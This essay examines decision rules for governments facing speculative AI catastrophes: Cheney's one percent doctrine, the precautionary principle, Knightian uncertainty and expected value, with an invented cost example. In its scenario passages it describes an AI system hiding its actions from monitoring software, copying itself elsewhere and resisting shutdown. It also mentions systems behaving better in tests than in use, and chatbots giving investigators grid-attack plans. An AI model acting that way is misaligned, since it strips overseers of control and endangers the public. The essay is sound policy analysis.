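# Decision rules for governments facing speculative catastrophic AI scenarios

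## The choice a government faces

A speculative catastrophic AI scenario is a possible outcome of building or using artificial intelligence (AI) that would do very great harm, has never happened, and has a probability that nobody can estimate from past cases. Governments more often deal with risks that have a record. For example, transport officials deciding whether to pay for guardrails can look up how many cars left the road in earlier years. Officials have no such record when they decide whether to restrict an AI company because its product might one day contribute to millions of deaths. They still have to choose, because leaving the company alone is also a decision.

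### Three scenarios

The most discussed scenario is loss of control over an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, applies the term to cases where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, a system that runs a company's computers might hide its actions from the monitoring software, copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep working after its operators try to shut it down. Some experts think such a scenario could end in human extinction, and others think it implausible at any scale. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. That judgment is now dated. In September 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday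 scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the developer OpenAI had rewritten its safety rules after an incident that exposed "aggressive rogue AI swarms". Such an incident is still far smaller than the scenario, in which nobody gets control back.

In a second scenario, a few people without laboratory training use an AI model as their tutor and release a dangerous pathogen. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop such a group.

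The third is a failure of infrastructure. Companies have begun to use AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision, in finance and energy management. If many agents run on the same underlying model, one flaw could make them all fail together, and a long enough failure of the power grid would also cut off water, food and medicine. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far of such linked failures in systems already in use. People could also cause the failure on purpose. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to give them workable plans for attacking the power grid.

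Officials know something about how bad pandemics and blackouts get because both have happened, although no AI system has yet caused a catastrophic one. They have no such record for loss of control over an AI system.

### Why the state is under pressure to act first

States often regulate after the first accident. Much of aviation safety grew out of crash investigations, and this approach works because the industry and the public survive each crash and learn from it. It works badly when an accident might leave nobody to learn from it, or when the damage can't be undone. For example, once a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the model. Bengio and colleagues add that preparing for loss of control could take a long time, so a government that waits for it to happen may start useful measures too late.

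Competition is another reason. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, even if every company would be better off if they all slowed down. A company can pause its own work, but only governments can make its competitors pause too. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have both halted some development over safety concerns and then resumed it with new safeguards. Scribner reports that in July 2026 both backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability.

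Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reports that the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, responded to warnings of an extinction-level event by calling for Britain to lead in addressing the threats. Official planning for hypothetical disasters is not new. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price terrorist attacks that have not occurred, and wants the same done for the most severe AI risks.

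On the other side, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute, welcomed policymakers' shift away from extinction risks because money and attention are scarce and nearer harms needed them more. It rested partly on the premise that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. That premise has not lasted. Kornbluh writes that by November 2026 the testing organization METR had found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. The point about scarce resources does not depend on that premise, since a ministry that spends its budget on a disaster that never happens has less to spend on actual harms.

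### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The standard vocabulary for decisions without past cases comes from the American economist Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight 1921) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. A fire insurer cannot say which house will burn but knows roughly how many in 100,000 will. Uncertainty, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty, arises when a situation is so unusual that nobody can form such a group. Knight thought the difference so great that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". The arrival of AI systems more capable than people looks like a clear case of Knightian uncertainty, since there is no group of earlier civilizations that built such systems from which to estimate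 the chance of survival.

Knight qualified his distinction between risk and uncertainty in a way that later users tend to leave out. He held that the distinction makes no difference to how a person acts in an isolated case, because the person forms an estimate, expresses it as odds and treats it like any other odds. Knight doubted that sensible people often see a case as wholly isolated, but he made an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophe on a national scale is close to that exception, so Knight gives less support than he seems to for the view that governments should disregard estimates they cannot check.

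The British economist John Maynard Keynes independently reached a related view in the same year, 1921. He held that a probability is the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, and that many such degrees have no number. Some cannot even be ranked against each other. A walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds may have no rational ground for calling rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. One way they do this is by assuming that the future will resemble the present. People who apply that assumption to AI may conclude that it will not ruin the world because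 earlier inventions did not, which may be true, but the assumption is not evidence about AI.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has adapted these ideas for regulators. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates three conditions:

- Under risk, officials can name the possible outcomes and give each a probability.
- Under Knightian uncertainty, they can name the outcomes but cannot give them probabilities.
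- Under ignorance, they cannot even say what kind of harm, or how much of it, they face.

Sunstein uses the term bounded uncertainty for cases between the first two, where officials know, for example, that a probability is between 10 and 20 percent but know nothing more. The AI scenarios fall into different categories. Engineers might be able to bound the probability of a linked failure of the power grid. Loss of control falls somewhere between Knightian uncertainty and ignorance, because people can name the end state but have only a hazy idea of how it would come about.

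Many economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labrador retrievers' choices about cars and strangers, but this does not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. That narrow point seems right. A choice reveals what someone believes, but whether the belief deserves any weight in public policy is a separate question. The question arises for AI because experts do offer probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

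### Mistakes and their prices

A government can err by acting against a threat that is not real (a false alarm) or by failing to act against one that is (a miss). Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who move early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

Both terms describe outcomes, but a fair judgment of officials must consider what they knew when they decided. Overreaction means spending or restricting more than the threat warranted given that knowledge, and neglect means doing less than it warranted. A mayor who evacuates a coast before a hurricane that then veers out to sea has raised a false alarm without overreacting. Speculative scenarios add another difficulty because a successful precaution and a false alarm can look identical afterwards. If a government halts a line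 of AI research and no disaster follows, the halt may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent.

A precaution can also create a new danger, called a countervailing risk, which is separate from the precaution's expense and any benefits lost. The most common example in American debates is that Chinese developers may take the lead if the United States slows its own companies. Whether that would be more dangerous is open to argument, but a government's assessment is incomplete if it leaves this risk out.

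To compare harms with costs, analysts use expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a town has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a flood that would do 100 million dollars of damage, its expected loss from flooding is 2 million dollars a year. The method needs a probability, which officials don't have under Knightian uncertainty. It also needs a common unit. Where people may die, officials use the value of a statistical life, a price for small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose a safety rule lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average it saves one life, though nobody can say whose. If each person would pay 100 dollars for that reduction, together they would pay 10 million dollars, about the figure US officials use.

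### An invented example

The rules are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a government faces one speculative AI catastrophe that would kill 34 million people, about one in every 240 now alive. If each life is valued at 10 million dollars, the loss is 340 trillion dollars. The government is considering two measures.

| Measure | Content | Cost | Effect on the probability of the catastrophe |
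|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compulsory testing of AI models and reporting of the results | 2 billion dollars | Cuts it by a tenth |
| B | A halt of some years to frontier development, the building of the most capable AI models | 3 trillion dollars | Cuts it by half |

All these numbers are invented. Measure A cuts the probability by a tenth and measure B cuts it by half, so a probability of 10 in 1,000 would fall to 9 in 1,000 under measure A and to 5 in 1,000 under measure B. Measure B therefore reduces the probability five times as much as measure A, but costs 1,500 times as much. Neither cost includes risks the measure itself might create, which could be large for measure B if development moved to countries without a halt.

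The example makes the government's choice easier than it would be in practice, because a real cabinet would be nearly as unsure of what a testing law achieves as of the danger itself. The 340 trillion is also rough. The value of a statistical life comes from small changes in risk spread over many people, and a society that lost tens of millions at once would lose a great deal that the multiplication leaves out. The example also does not give the probability of the catastrophe.

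Four positions would lead this government to different choices. Under the one percent doctrine, a rule attributed to Dick Cheney, US vice president from 2001 to 2009, the government would treat a one percent chance of a catastrophic threat as a certainty when choosing its response. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm; some versions rely on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Expected-value analysis requires the missing probability or, failing that, the break-even probability, above which a measure is worth its cost. The fourth position is that a probability without a sound basis should not guide policy, however large the possible harm. The four positions differ on whether the available probabilities of AI catastrophe are usable, whether a government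 can safely wait for better evidence, and whether a low threshold for action leads to overreaction in practice.

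## The one percent doctrine

### The briefing of November 2001

The one percent doctrine goes back to a November 2001 meeting in the White House Situation Room, described in Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the book that gave the rule its name. George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, of intelligence that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney said that the United States needed a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In the passage that Suskind read on PBS NewsHour,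 Cheney added that the matter was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence".

This wording comes from Suskind's account of a closed meeting, published more than four years after the meeting took place. Suskind also claims that the remark set the standard for the administration's actions for years. As quoted, Cheney's sentence concerns a single threat, but he also spoke of a new type of threat, which suggests that he had more than one in mind.

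The contacts with bin Laden are better documented. Tenet describes them in his memoir, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Al Qaeda's primary threat is nuclear, book says*. The scientists belonged to Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, a group founded by two retired employees of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, officially for relief work in Afghanistan. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, one of the founders, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, met bin Laden twice and told him what infrastructure a nuclear weapons program needs. Mahmood later failed polygraph tests about the meetings. The center's *Reevaluating Al-Qa`ida's Weapons of Mass Destruction Capabilities* found no evidence that al-Qaeda's pursuit of a nuclear weapon ever went beyond discussion. That does not prove Cheney wrong, because a threat with a one percent chance of being real will almost always turn out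 not to be.

### The case for a low threshold

The best argument for acting on so small a chance is that groups planning a surprise attack work hard to hide it. A lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a hazard such as river pollution, which shows signs as it develops. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener 2006) cites a list of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, that turned out to be more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. However, the list leaves out cases where the agencies overestimated a threat, such as Iraq in 2003.

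Suskind describes a case from early 2003 in which requiring evidence helped al-Qaeda. Saudi Arabia had arrested several suspected militants, then released some of them for lack of evidence. An informant close to al-Qaeda's leaders later told the CIA that one of the released men ran the group's operations on the Arabian Peninsula. This man had reported to al-Zawahiri on a plan to attack the New York subway with cyanide. Al-Zawahiri called off the attack 45 days before it was due to take place, and the CIA learned of the plan only afterwards. But everything the CIA learned came from a seized computer and an informant, so the case supports harder investigation at least as well as it supports using force on suspicion.

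A nuclear explosion in a city is also irreversible. During the Cold War the United States relied on deterrence, the threat of retaliation, to prevent a nuclear attack. Stern and Wiener note that deterrence works badly against people who have no territory to lose and are willing to die. If officials must wait for proof that such people are a threat, the attacker decides when they get it, and they may not get it until the attack happens. Tenet wrote that al-Qaeda leaders in Saudi Arabia tried in 2002 and 2003 to buy what he described as three Russian nuclear devices on the black market.

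### What the rule says

Under the doctrine, if there is at least a 1 percent chance that a catastrophic threat is real, the government should respond as it would if the threat were certain. An official can think it 99 percent likely that the scientists are harmless and still follow this rule, because Cheney spoke only of treating the threat as a certainty "in terms of our response".

"Response" can mean acting with full force, by taking the measures a government would take against a proven threat, such as bombing a site or banning a technology. It can also mean investigating with full effort, using as many people and as much money as the government would devote to a proven threat. If the threat turns out not to be real, the investigators will have lost some months of work, but a bombing will have killed people.

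Suskind favors reading the doctrine as a call for full force. He told The American Prospect that it separates analysis from action and makes "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. Cheney's dismissal of the search for evidence fits this reading. The scientists' treatment, however, was closer to an investigation. Pakistan detained them, and investigators questioned Mahmood. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, recounts that in December 2001 President George W. Bush added two of the scientists and their group to a list of supporters of terrorism.

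The investigative reading is much easier to defend, since the government replaces a guess of one percent with a better estimate before doing anything irreversible. It is also a much weaker doctrine, because a government that treated a threat as certain would not need to find out whether it was real.

### The rule applied to the invented example

Suppose the government in the invented example learns that the AI catastrophe, which would cost 340 trillion dollars, has a probability of exactly 1 percent. Under the doctrine, it calculates as if the catastrophe were certain. The halt to frontier development cuts the probability by half, so the government credits the halt with saving 170 trillion dollars.

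| Measure | Cost | Benefit if the catastrophe is treated as certain | Expected benefit at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: testing and reporting | 2 billion dollars | 34 trillion dollars | 340 billion dollars |
| B: halt to frontier development | 3 trillion dollars | 170 trillion dollars | 1.7 trillion dollars |

A government that applies the doctrine at full force orders the halt, because the benefit of 170 trillion dollars far exceeds the cost of 3 trillion. But the expected benefit is 1.7 trillion, so the halt loses 1.3 trillion dollars on average. Measure A is worth its cost on either calculation. It is also the closest to an investigation, since it requires companies to find out what their models can do. The doctrine therefore changes only the decision on the halt, the expensive measure, where a mistake costs the most.

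The exaggeration grows as p falls toward the threshold. Treating the catastrophe as certain doubles the benefit when its probability is 50 percent, but multiplies it by 100 when the probability is 1 percent. The doctrine does not cover probabilities below 1 percent. If the government falls back on expected value there, a rise in the estimate from 0.99 to 1 percent increases the value of the halt from about 1.7 trillion dollars to 170 trillion. If it instead ignores anything below the threshold, it disregards a 0.99 percent chance of 34 million deaths, an expected loss of more than 300,000 lives.

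Nobody can estimate the chance of a speculative catastrophe precisely enough to distinguish 0.99 percent from 1 percent, and many could not distinguish 1 percent from a tenth of that. Cheney wanted to free the response from analysis, but his threshold makes the response depend on the analysts' estimate, which they may have reasons to overstate. Stern and Wiener cite Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, who found that Israeli intelligence officers had learned to give bleak assessments after failing to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973. An officer could expect punishment for missing a threat but few complaints for predicting a disaster that never came. Under a one percent rule, a small bias of this kind can trigger the full response.

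The doctrine also does not properly account for cost. In the formal version, the government would pay up to 170 trillion dollars for the halt, more than the world produces in a year. Cheney's own version leaves out both cost and the risks created by the response. This fault is more serious than it would be in a rule for cheap precautions, because measures that suit a proven catastrophe, such as wars and bans, tend to be expensive and dangerous.

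The doctrine also does not help a government that faces several threats at once. Suppose there are 100 independent threats, each with a 1 percent chance of being real. The chance that none is real is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one is real is about 63 percent. Cheney had a point, since a government that dismissed all 100 as unlikely would probably miss a real one. But his rule requires the government to treat all 100 as certain, when on average only one is real. If each response cost as much as the halt, the total would be 300 trillion dollars. The government would run out of money early, and the rule gives it no reason to address one threat before another, because all of them count as certain.

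Fully investigating all 100 would cost far less, but skilled investigators are scarce too. Suskind told The American Prospect that a single question from President Bush could throw parts of the government into a frenzy for days or weeks, even when intelligence officers knew it was not the right question.

The response to one threat may also create another. If there is a 1 percent chance that a halt would let a hostile state build the dangerous system first, with equally terrible results, the government must treat that as certain too. The doctrine then requires the government both to order the halt and not to order it.

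### Precaution as a national security strategy

In September 2002, ten months after the briefing, the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that put similar reasoning in writing, without a numerical threshold. The United States would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", because "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". Stern and Wiener, a terrorism scholar and a law professor, argue that this was the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. They compare Bush's warning against waiting for threats to materialize with a remark that same year by Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down. The usual political positions on precaution were reversed. The Bush administration opposed precaution on climate change, and one of its officials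 called the principle a "mythical concept", while Germany's foreign minister, a Green, wanted firmer evidence before anyone attacked Iraq.

The French scholar Olivier Godard objected that careful versions of the precautionary principle call for proportionate and provisional measures, and an invasion is neither. Stern and Wiener reply that the strategy of preventive war matches more aggressive versions of the principle. Their comparison holds best for the burden of proof. Traditionally, a state that strikes first in self-defense must show that an attack on it is imminent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments argued instead that Saddam Hussein had to show he had no weapons of mass destruction. Some environmental campaigners similarly want the maker of a chemical to show that it is safe before anyone may use it.

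Shifting the burden of proof can be sensible when the other party has the information, but proving that something does not exist is very hard. Stern and Wiener point out that if Hussein had handed over some weapons, he would have been suspected of hiding more, and if he had denied having any, he would have seemed to be obstructing. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 and found no weapons, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. A test that the suspect fails regardless of the evidence gives the government no information about the threat.

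Stern and Wiener would replace both the shifted burden of proof and worst-case thinking with what they call a full portfolio analysis. A measure is worth taking if the reduction in the risk it targets (TR) plus any side benefits (AB) is greater than its costs (C) plus the increase in countervailing risks (CR), or TR + AB > C + CR. The purpose is to make officials consider all four before they act, including the harms they cannot count. Stern and Wiener do not expect a precise sum in dollars.

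They agree with Cheney that a low probability is no excuse for ignoring a threat. If an attack that would kill 500,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, and they would add to that figure because people mind one great disaster more than many scattered deaths. Under the one percent doctrine, the government would treat the attack as certain and count all 500,000 deaths.

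They also think the public argument over whether Iraq had the weapons was partly beside the point. Even when a threat is real, that alone doesn't justify acting, because the measure may fail or do more harm than the threat. And a cheap and effective measure may be worthwhile even when the threat is only a possibility.

Stern and Wiener propose a review office to make sure that counterterrorism measures get this analysis. Since 1981 a White House office has reviewed the costs and benefits of major regulations, including health and environmental rules, and it can send a proposal back if the analysis is poor. Stern and Wiener found no sign of an equivalent for military or intelligence measures. They suggest that the National Security Council could do the job, or a joint group that included the regulatory reviewers.

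The obvious objection is that a review would delay action. They answer that officials can analyze likely scenarios in advance and shorten the review in an emergency, and that the governments that invaded Iraq had months to think. They would not make the results binding, because an enemy who knew the government had to follow its own analysis could exploit that obligation.

A review of this kind would suit a decision about halting AI development, which no government would have to make overnight. But the White House office works because it reviews agencies that answer to the president, and it would have much less power over a measure that the president and vice president wanted. The analysis also depends on accurate forecasts. Stern and Wiener concede that before the war, even a low probability that Iraq had such weapons, combined with predictions of a cheap and easy campaign, could have made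 the invasion appear justified. They think a careful analysis would have exposed the flaws in those predictions.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

British prime minister Tony Blair defended the Iraq war in March 2004 by arguing that the "balance of risk" had changed. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Runciman (2004) replied that a government might reasonably put a threat in a class of its own if it endangered all human life, as a large asteroid would. He argued that terrorism did not pose that kind of threat, so Blair had to compare its dangers with those of the war. Some AI scenarios end in human extinction and would meet Runciman's condition, so his answer to Blair does not settle whether a government may act on a small chance of losing control of AI.

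The proposals that most resemble Cheney's doctrine are those to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills for such a ban. Andrea Miotti, a prominent campaigner for a ban and the head of the non-profit ControlAI, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (TIME, September 2026).

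Miotti shares Cheney's impatience with waiting, but does not present the danger as a one percent chance. The phrase "another warning shot" implies that there has already been at least one. Earlier, in *The AI Ban We Need*, Miotti (2025) argued that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more competent than people, and that many experts expected superintelligence within five years. Another article is titled *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats the threat as real and present in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026). In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because, as he wrote in TIME, it asked for too little.

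People who think catastrophe is likely don't need the one percent doctrine to justify a halt. At a probability of 20 percent, the halt in the invented example has an expected benefit of 34 trillion dollars, more than ten times its cost. To answer Miotti, a critic would therefore have to show that the probability estimate is too high, that a ban would not work, or that it would create worse dangers. Showing that Cheney's rule is irrational would not be enough.

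Miotti and others also claim that states would give up little by agreeing to a ban. A 2026 guest commentary for the British defense institute RUSI argued that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all governments could in principle agree to prohibit it. But this argument depends on the technology staying uncontrollable, and a government that expected to solve the control problem first would see much to gain by breaking the agreement.

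The claim that even a one percent chance of extinction justifies a halt is harder to classify, because it may rest on Cheney's rule or on multiplying the probability by the harm. Extinction would kill about 240 times as many people as the catastrophe in the example. If the halt again cut the probability by half, its expected benefit at one percent would be about 400 trillion dollars, so a government could order it without treating extinction as certain. One way to tell the two arguments apart is to ask whether the speaker would reconsider if the halt cost far more or was likely to fail. Someone who is multiplying would have to reconsider, while a follower of Cheney's rule would reconsider only if the halt were too expensive or ineffective to justify even when extinction was certain.

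The argument from secrecy applies only partly to AI. A system that hid its actions from monitoring software would leave little evidence, as al-Qaeda did. But a developer can run its model thousands of times, look inside it and give outsiders access, whereas the CIA had no comparable access to al-Qaeda. Governments can therefore learn much more by investigating AI than they could by investigating a hidden terrorist cell, provided that companies have to cooperate and the system does not behave better in tests than it does in use.

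The closest parallel to the 2002 strategy is the burden of proof. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, objected to an earlier proposal for a pause by asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of the objection, the only solution would be to license an official body to build what the proposal forbids, and Ball thought that governments with armies and police forces were the worst candidates. Developers are better placed than Hussein was because they can produce evidence from weaker systems, but that evidence may not hold for a much more capable one. If governments insist on proof, a pause until superintelligence is shown to be safe becomes a permanent ban.

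## The precautionary principle and its critics

### Weak and strong forms

The precautionary principle emerged in environmental policy in the 1980s, largely because of hazards that governments had recognized too late. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos, for example, while scientists had not yet proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe harm. The most quoted of the principle's many wordings is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

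This weak form of the principle removes lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing, but leaves other excuses. Under a similar rule for AI, a minister could not reject compulsory testing merely because nobody has proved that AI could cause a catastrophe, but could still reject it because the tests cost too much or miss the dangerous behavior. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weak form unobjectionable, since people buy smoke alarms without proof of a coming fire. It does rule out some arguments about AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis has argued that governments should postpone any regulation aimed at AI's existential threat until regulators know more. Under a Rio-style rule, that reason would not be enough, but a government could still weigh his other argument, that regulation would hold back large and certain benefits.

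The strong form makes the developer prove safety. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 contains an early version, under which activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes another in full, the statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also drops Rio's limits and calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if the damage would be minor and reversible and the precautions would not be cost-effective.

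The strong form of the precautionary principle would bar a company from releasing its next AI model, and perhaps from training it, until the company showed that the model could not contribute to a catastrophe. Stern and Wiener criticized the same shift in the burden of proof in the case for invading Iraq.

### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version of the principle between the weak form, which requires very little of a government, and the strong form, which may require too much. He started from maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, and asked when a sensible person would follow it.

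Sunstein quotes an illustration of maximin in which one option brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and the other brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors the second option, which seems right if nobody knows the odds. But if the bullet had a one in ten million chance and the slap was nearly certain, many people would prefer to try for the 100 dollars.

As a rule for all occasions, maximin is far too timid. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* to work out what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner took three conditions from Rawls and added a fourth, that the threat be realistic:

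- Nobody can form reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy can bear the large cost of stabilizing emissions. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply, disputes that he found the common core of precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better, and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength. But a government can use Gardiner's conditions even if they don't capture everything people mean by precaution.

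Nassim Taleb and four co-authors defended precaution differently in a 2014 paper on genetically modified organisms. Their argument concerns ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler can rely on average returns only if no single loss would wipe him out. Small chances of ruin also add up. A society that takes 300 independent gambles, each with a 1 percent chance of ruin, has only about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. Taleb and his co-authors would therefore reserve the precautionary principle for harms that could spread through a whole system and leave local harms to ordinary risk management. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, they add that scientists' models of a complex system cover only part of it, so a clean record does not show that the system is safe.

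Frontier AI development resembles a series of such gambles, since companies keep training more capable models. Human extinction would be ruin in the full sense, but the 34 million deaths in the invented example would not, because humanity would survive them. The arithmetic also assumes that the chance of ruin stays the same each time, but it may fall as developers learn from each model, or rise if each model is more dangerous than the last. A society that gives up a technology also still faces other dangers, such as natural pandemics, that the technology might have reduced.

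Past arguments of this kind also give some reason for caution. Genetically modified crops were a main example for both Gardiner and Taleb, and the political theorist Jon Elster used maximin to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein finds both examples badly out of date. Years without a disaster suggest that people have been too quick to conclude that a new technology meets the conditions, although they cannot refute an argument about rare disasters.

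### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

Loss of control over an AI system probably meets the condition that probabilities be unreliable. Experts give numbers, but Sunstein sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years. A linked failure of the power grid fits the condition less well because it is closer to bounded uncertainty.

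There is also little dispute that tens of millions of deaths would be unacceptable. Maximin is attractive because it guarantees a minimum, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the chooser must find that minimum acceptable. But a precaution that may fail guarantees very little. Few of the measures under discussion could guarantee safety, because testing could miss a dangerous model and a country could secretly break a treaty banning superintelligence.

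The gains forgone are much more contentious. Whether a government can reasonably give them little weight depends on the policy. Compulsory testing gives up little, but a halt to frontier development gives up whatever benefits the unbuilt systems would have brought, and Sunstein expects AI to bring extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Supporters of a halt can reply that it only postpones these gains. That is true of most of the gains, but a patient who dies before a delayed drug arrives never benefits from it.

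The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, which would help supporters of a halt. This is plausible when the outcome is extinction and the gain is higher income. It is less plausible when the gain also includes saved lives, because people would then die under either policy and a government has to compare how many.

The other dispute is about which threats are realistic. In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to impose safety requirements on developers of frontier models. The industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed the fears behind it as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the threat of an AI catastrophe is realistic, mainly because so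 many leading AI experts are worried about it.

Counting worried experts is a weak test of whether a threat is plausible. The philosopher David Resnik offers a better one, which is whether scientific arguments support the threat, for example from precedent, analogy or coherence with what is already known. Loss of control of AI does reasonably well on this test. The rogue AI swarms that led OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules in 2026 are a precedent, though a small one. But the test is easy to pass, because Resnik does not require a plausible threat to be even minimally probable.

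Gardiner's rule has a deeper problem. It is meant for cases where probabilities are unreliable, but anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability to be tiny. Sunstein suggests a way out, since people may know that one outcome is extremely unlikely without being able to put numbers on the rest. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) doubt that anyone can sharply separate realistic situations from unrealistic ones. If an analyst's list of possible situations is too short, a useful precaution can seem to have no benefit, because the danger it guards against is missing from the list. If the list is too long, the analyst cannot rule out options that deserve rejection. Dominitz and Manski had earlier advised decision makers to draw up a "realistic" list, but now concede that this only replaced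 one vague term with another. They propose giving each situation a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form is that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. His clearest example is arsenic in American drinking water, where the government could not prove either the old limit or a proposed stricter one safe. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion caused more than 100 deaths a year. Each year, the proposed limit of 10 would cost over $200 million and might save as few as six lives. The expense could itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. The lowest estimate he cites is one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, which would mean almost 30 deaths a year from the new limit. Officials also feared that more expensive tap water would drive people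 to heavily contaminated private wells.

Sunstein mentions estimates of one death for every 7 million, 15 million or 50 million dollars in costs. At those rates, the 3 trillion dollar halt to AI development in the invented example would lead to roughly 60,000 to 430,000 deaths. He does not vouch for any of the figures, and researchers dispute whether such costs cause deaths at all. But if a developer must prove that its model will not kill anyone, a government held to the same standard could not prove this about its halt.

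A defender can answer that 430,000 deaths are far fewer than 34 million. That is a good reply, but it relies on comparing the two dangers, which the strong form of the principle does not require. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful mainly because they look at one danger at a time. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, assume nature is benign, and notice vivid dangers before dull ones. People on both sides of the AI debate do something similar. Campaigners for a ban picture a machine that nobody can switch off, opponents picture China in the lead, and both can describe their own policy as the cautious one.

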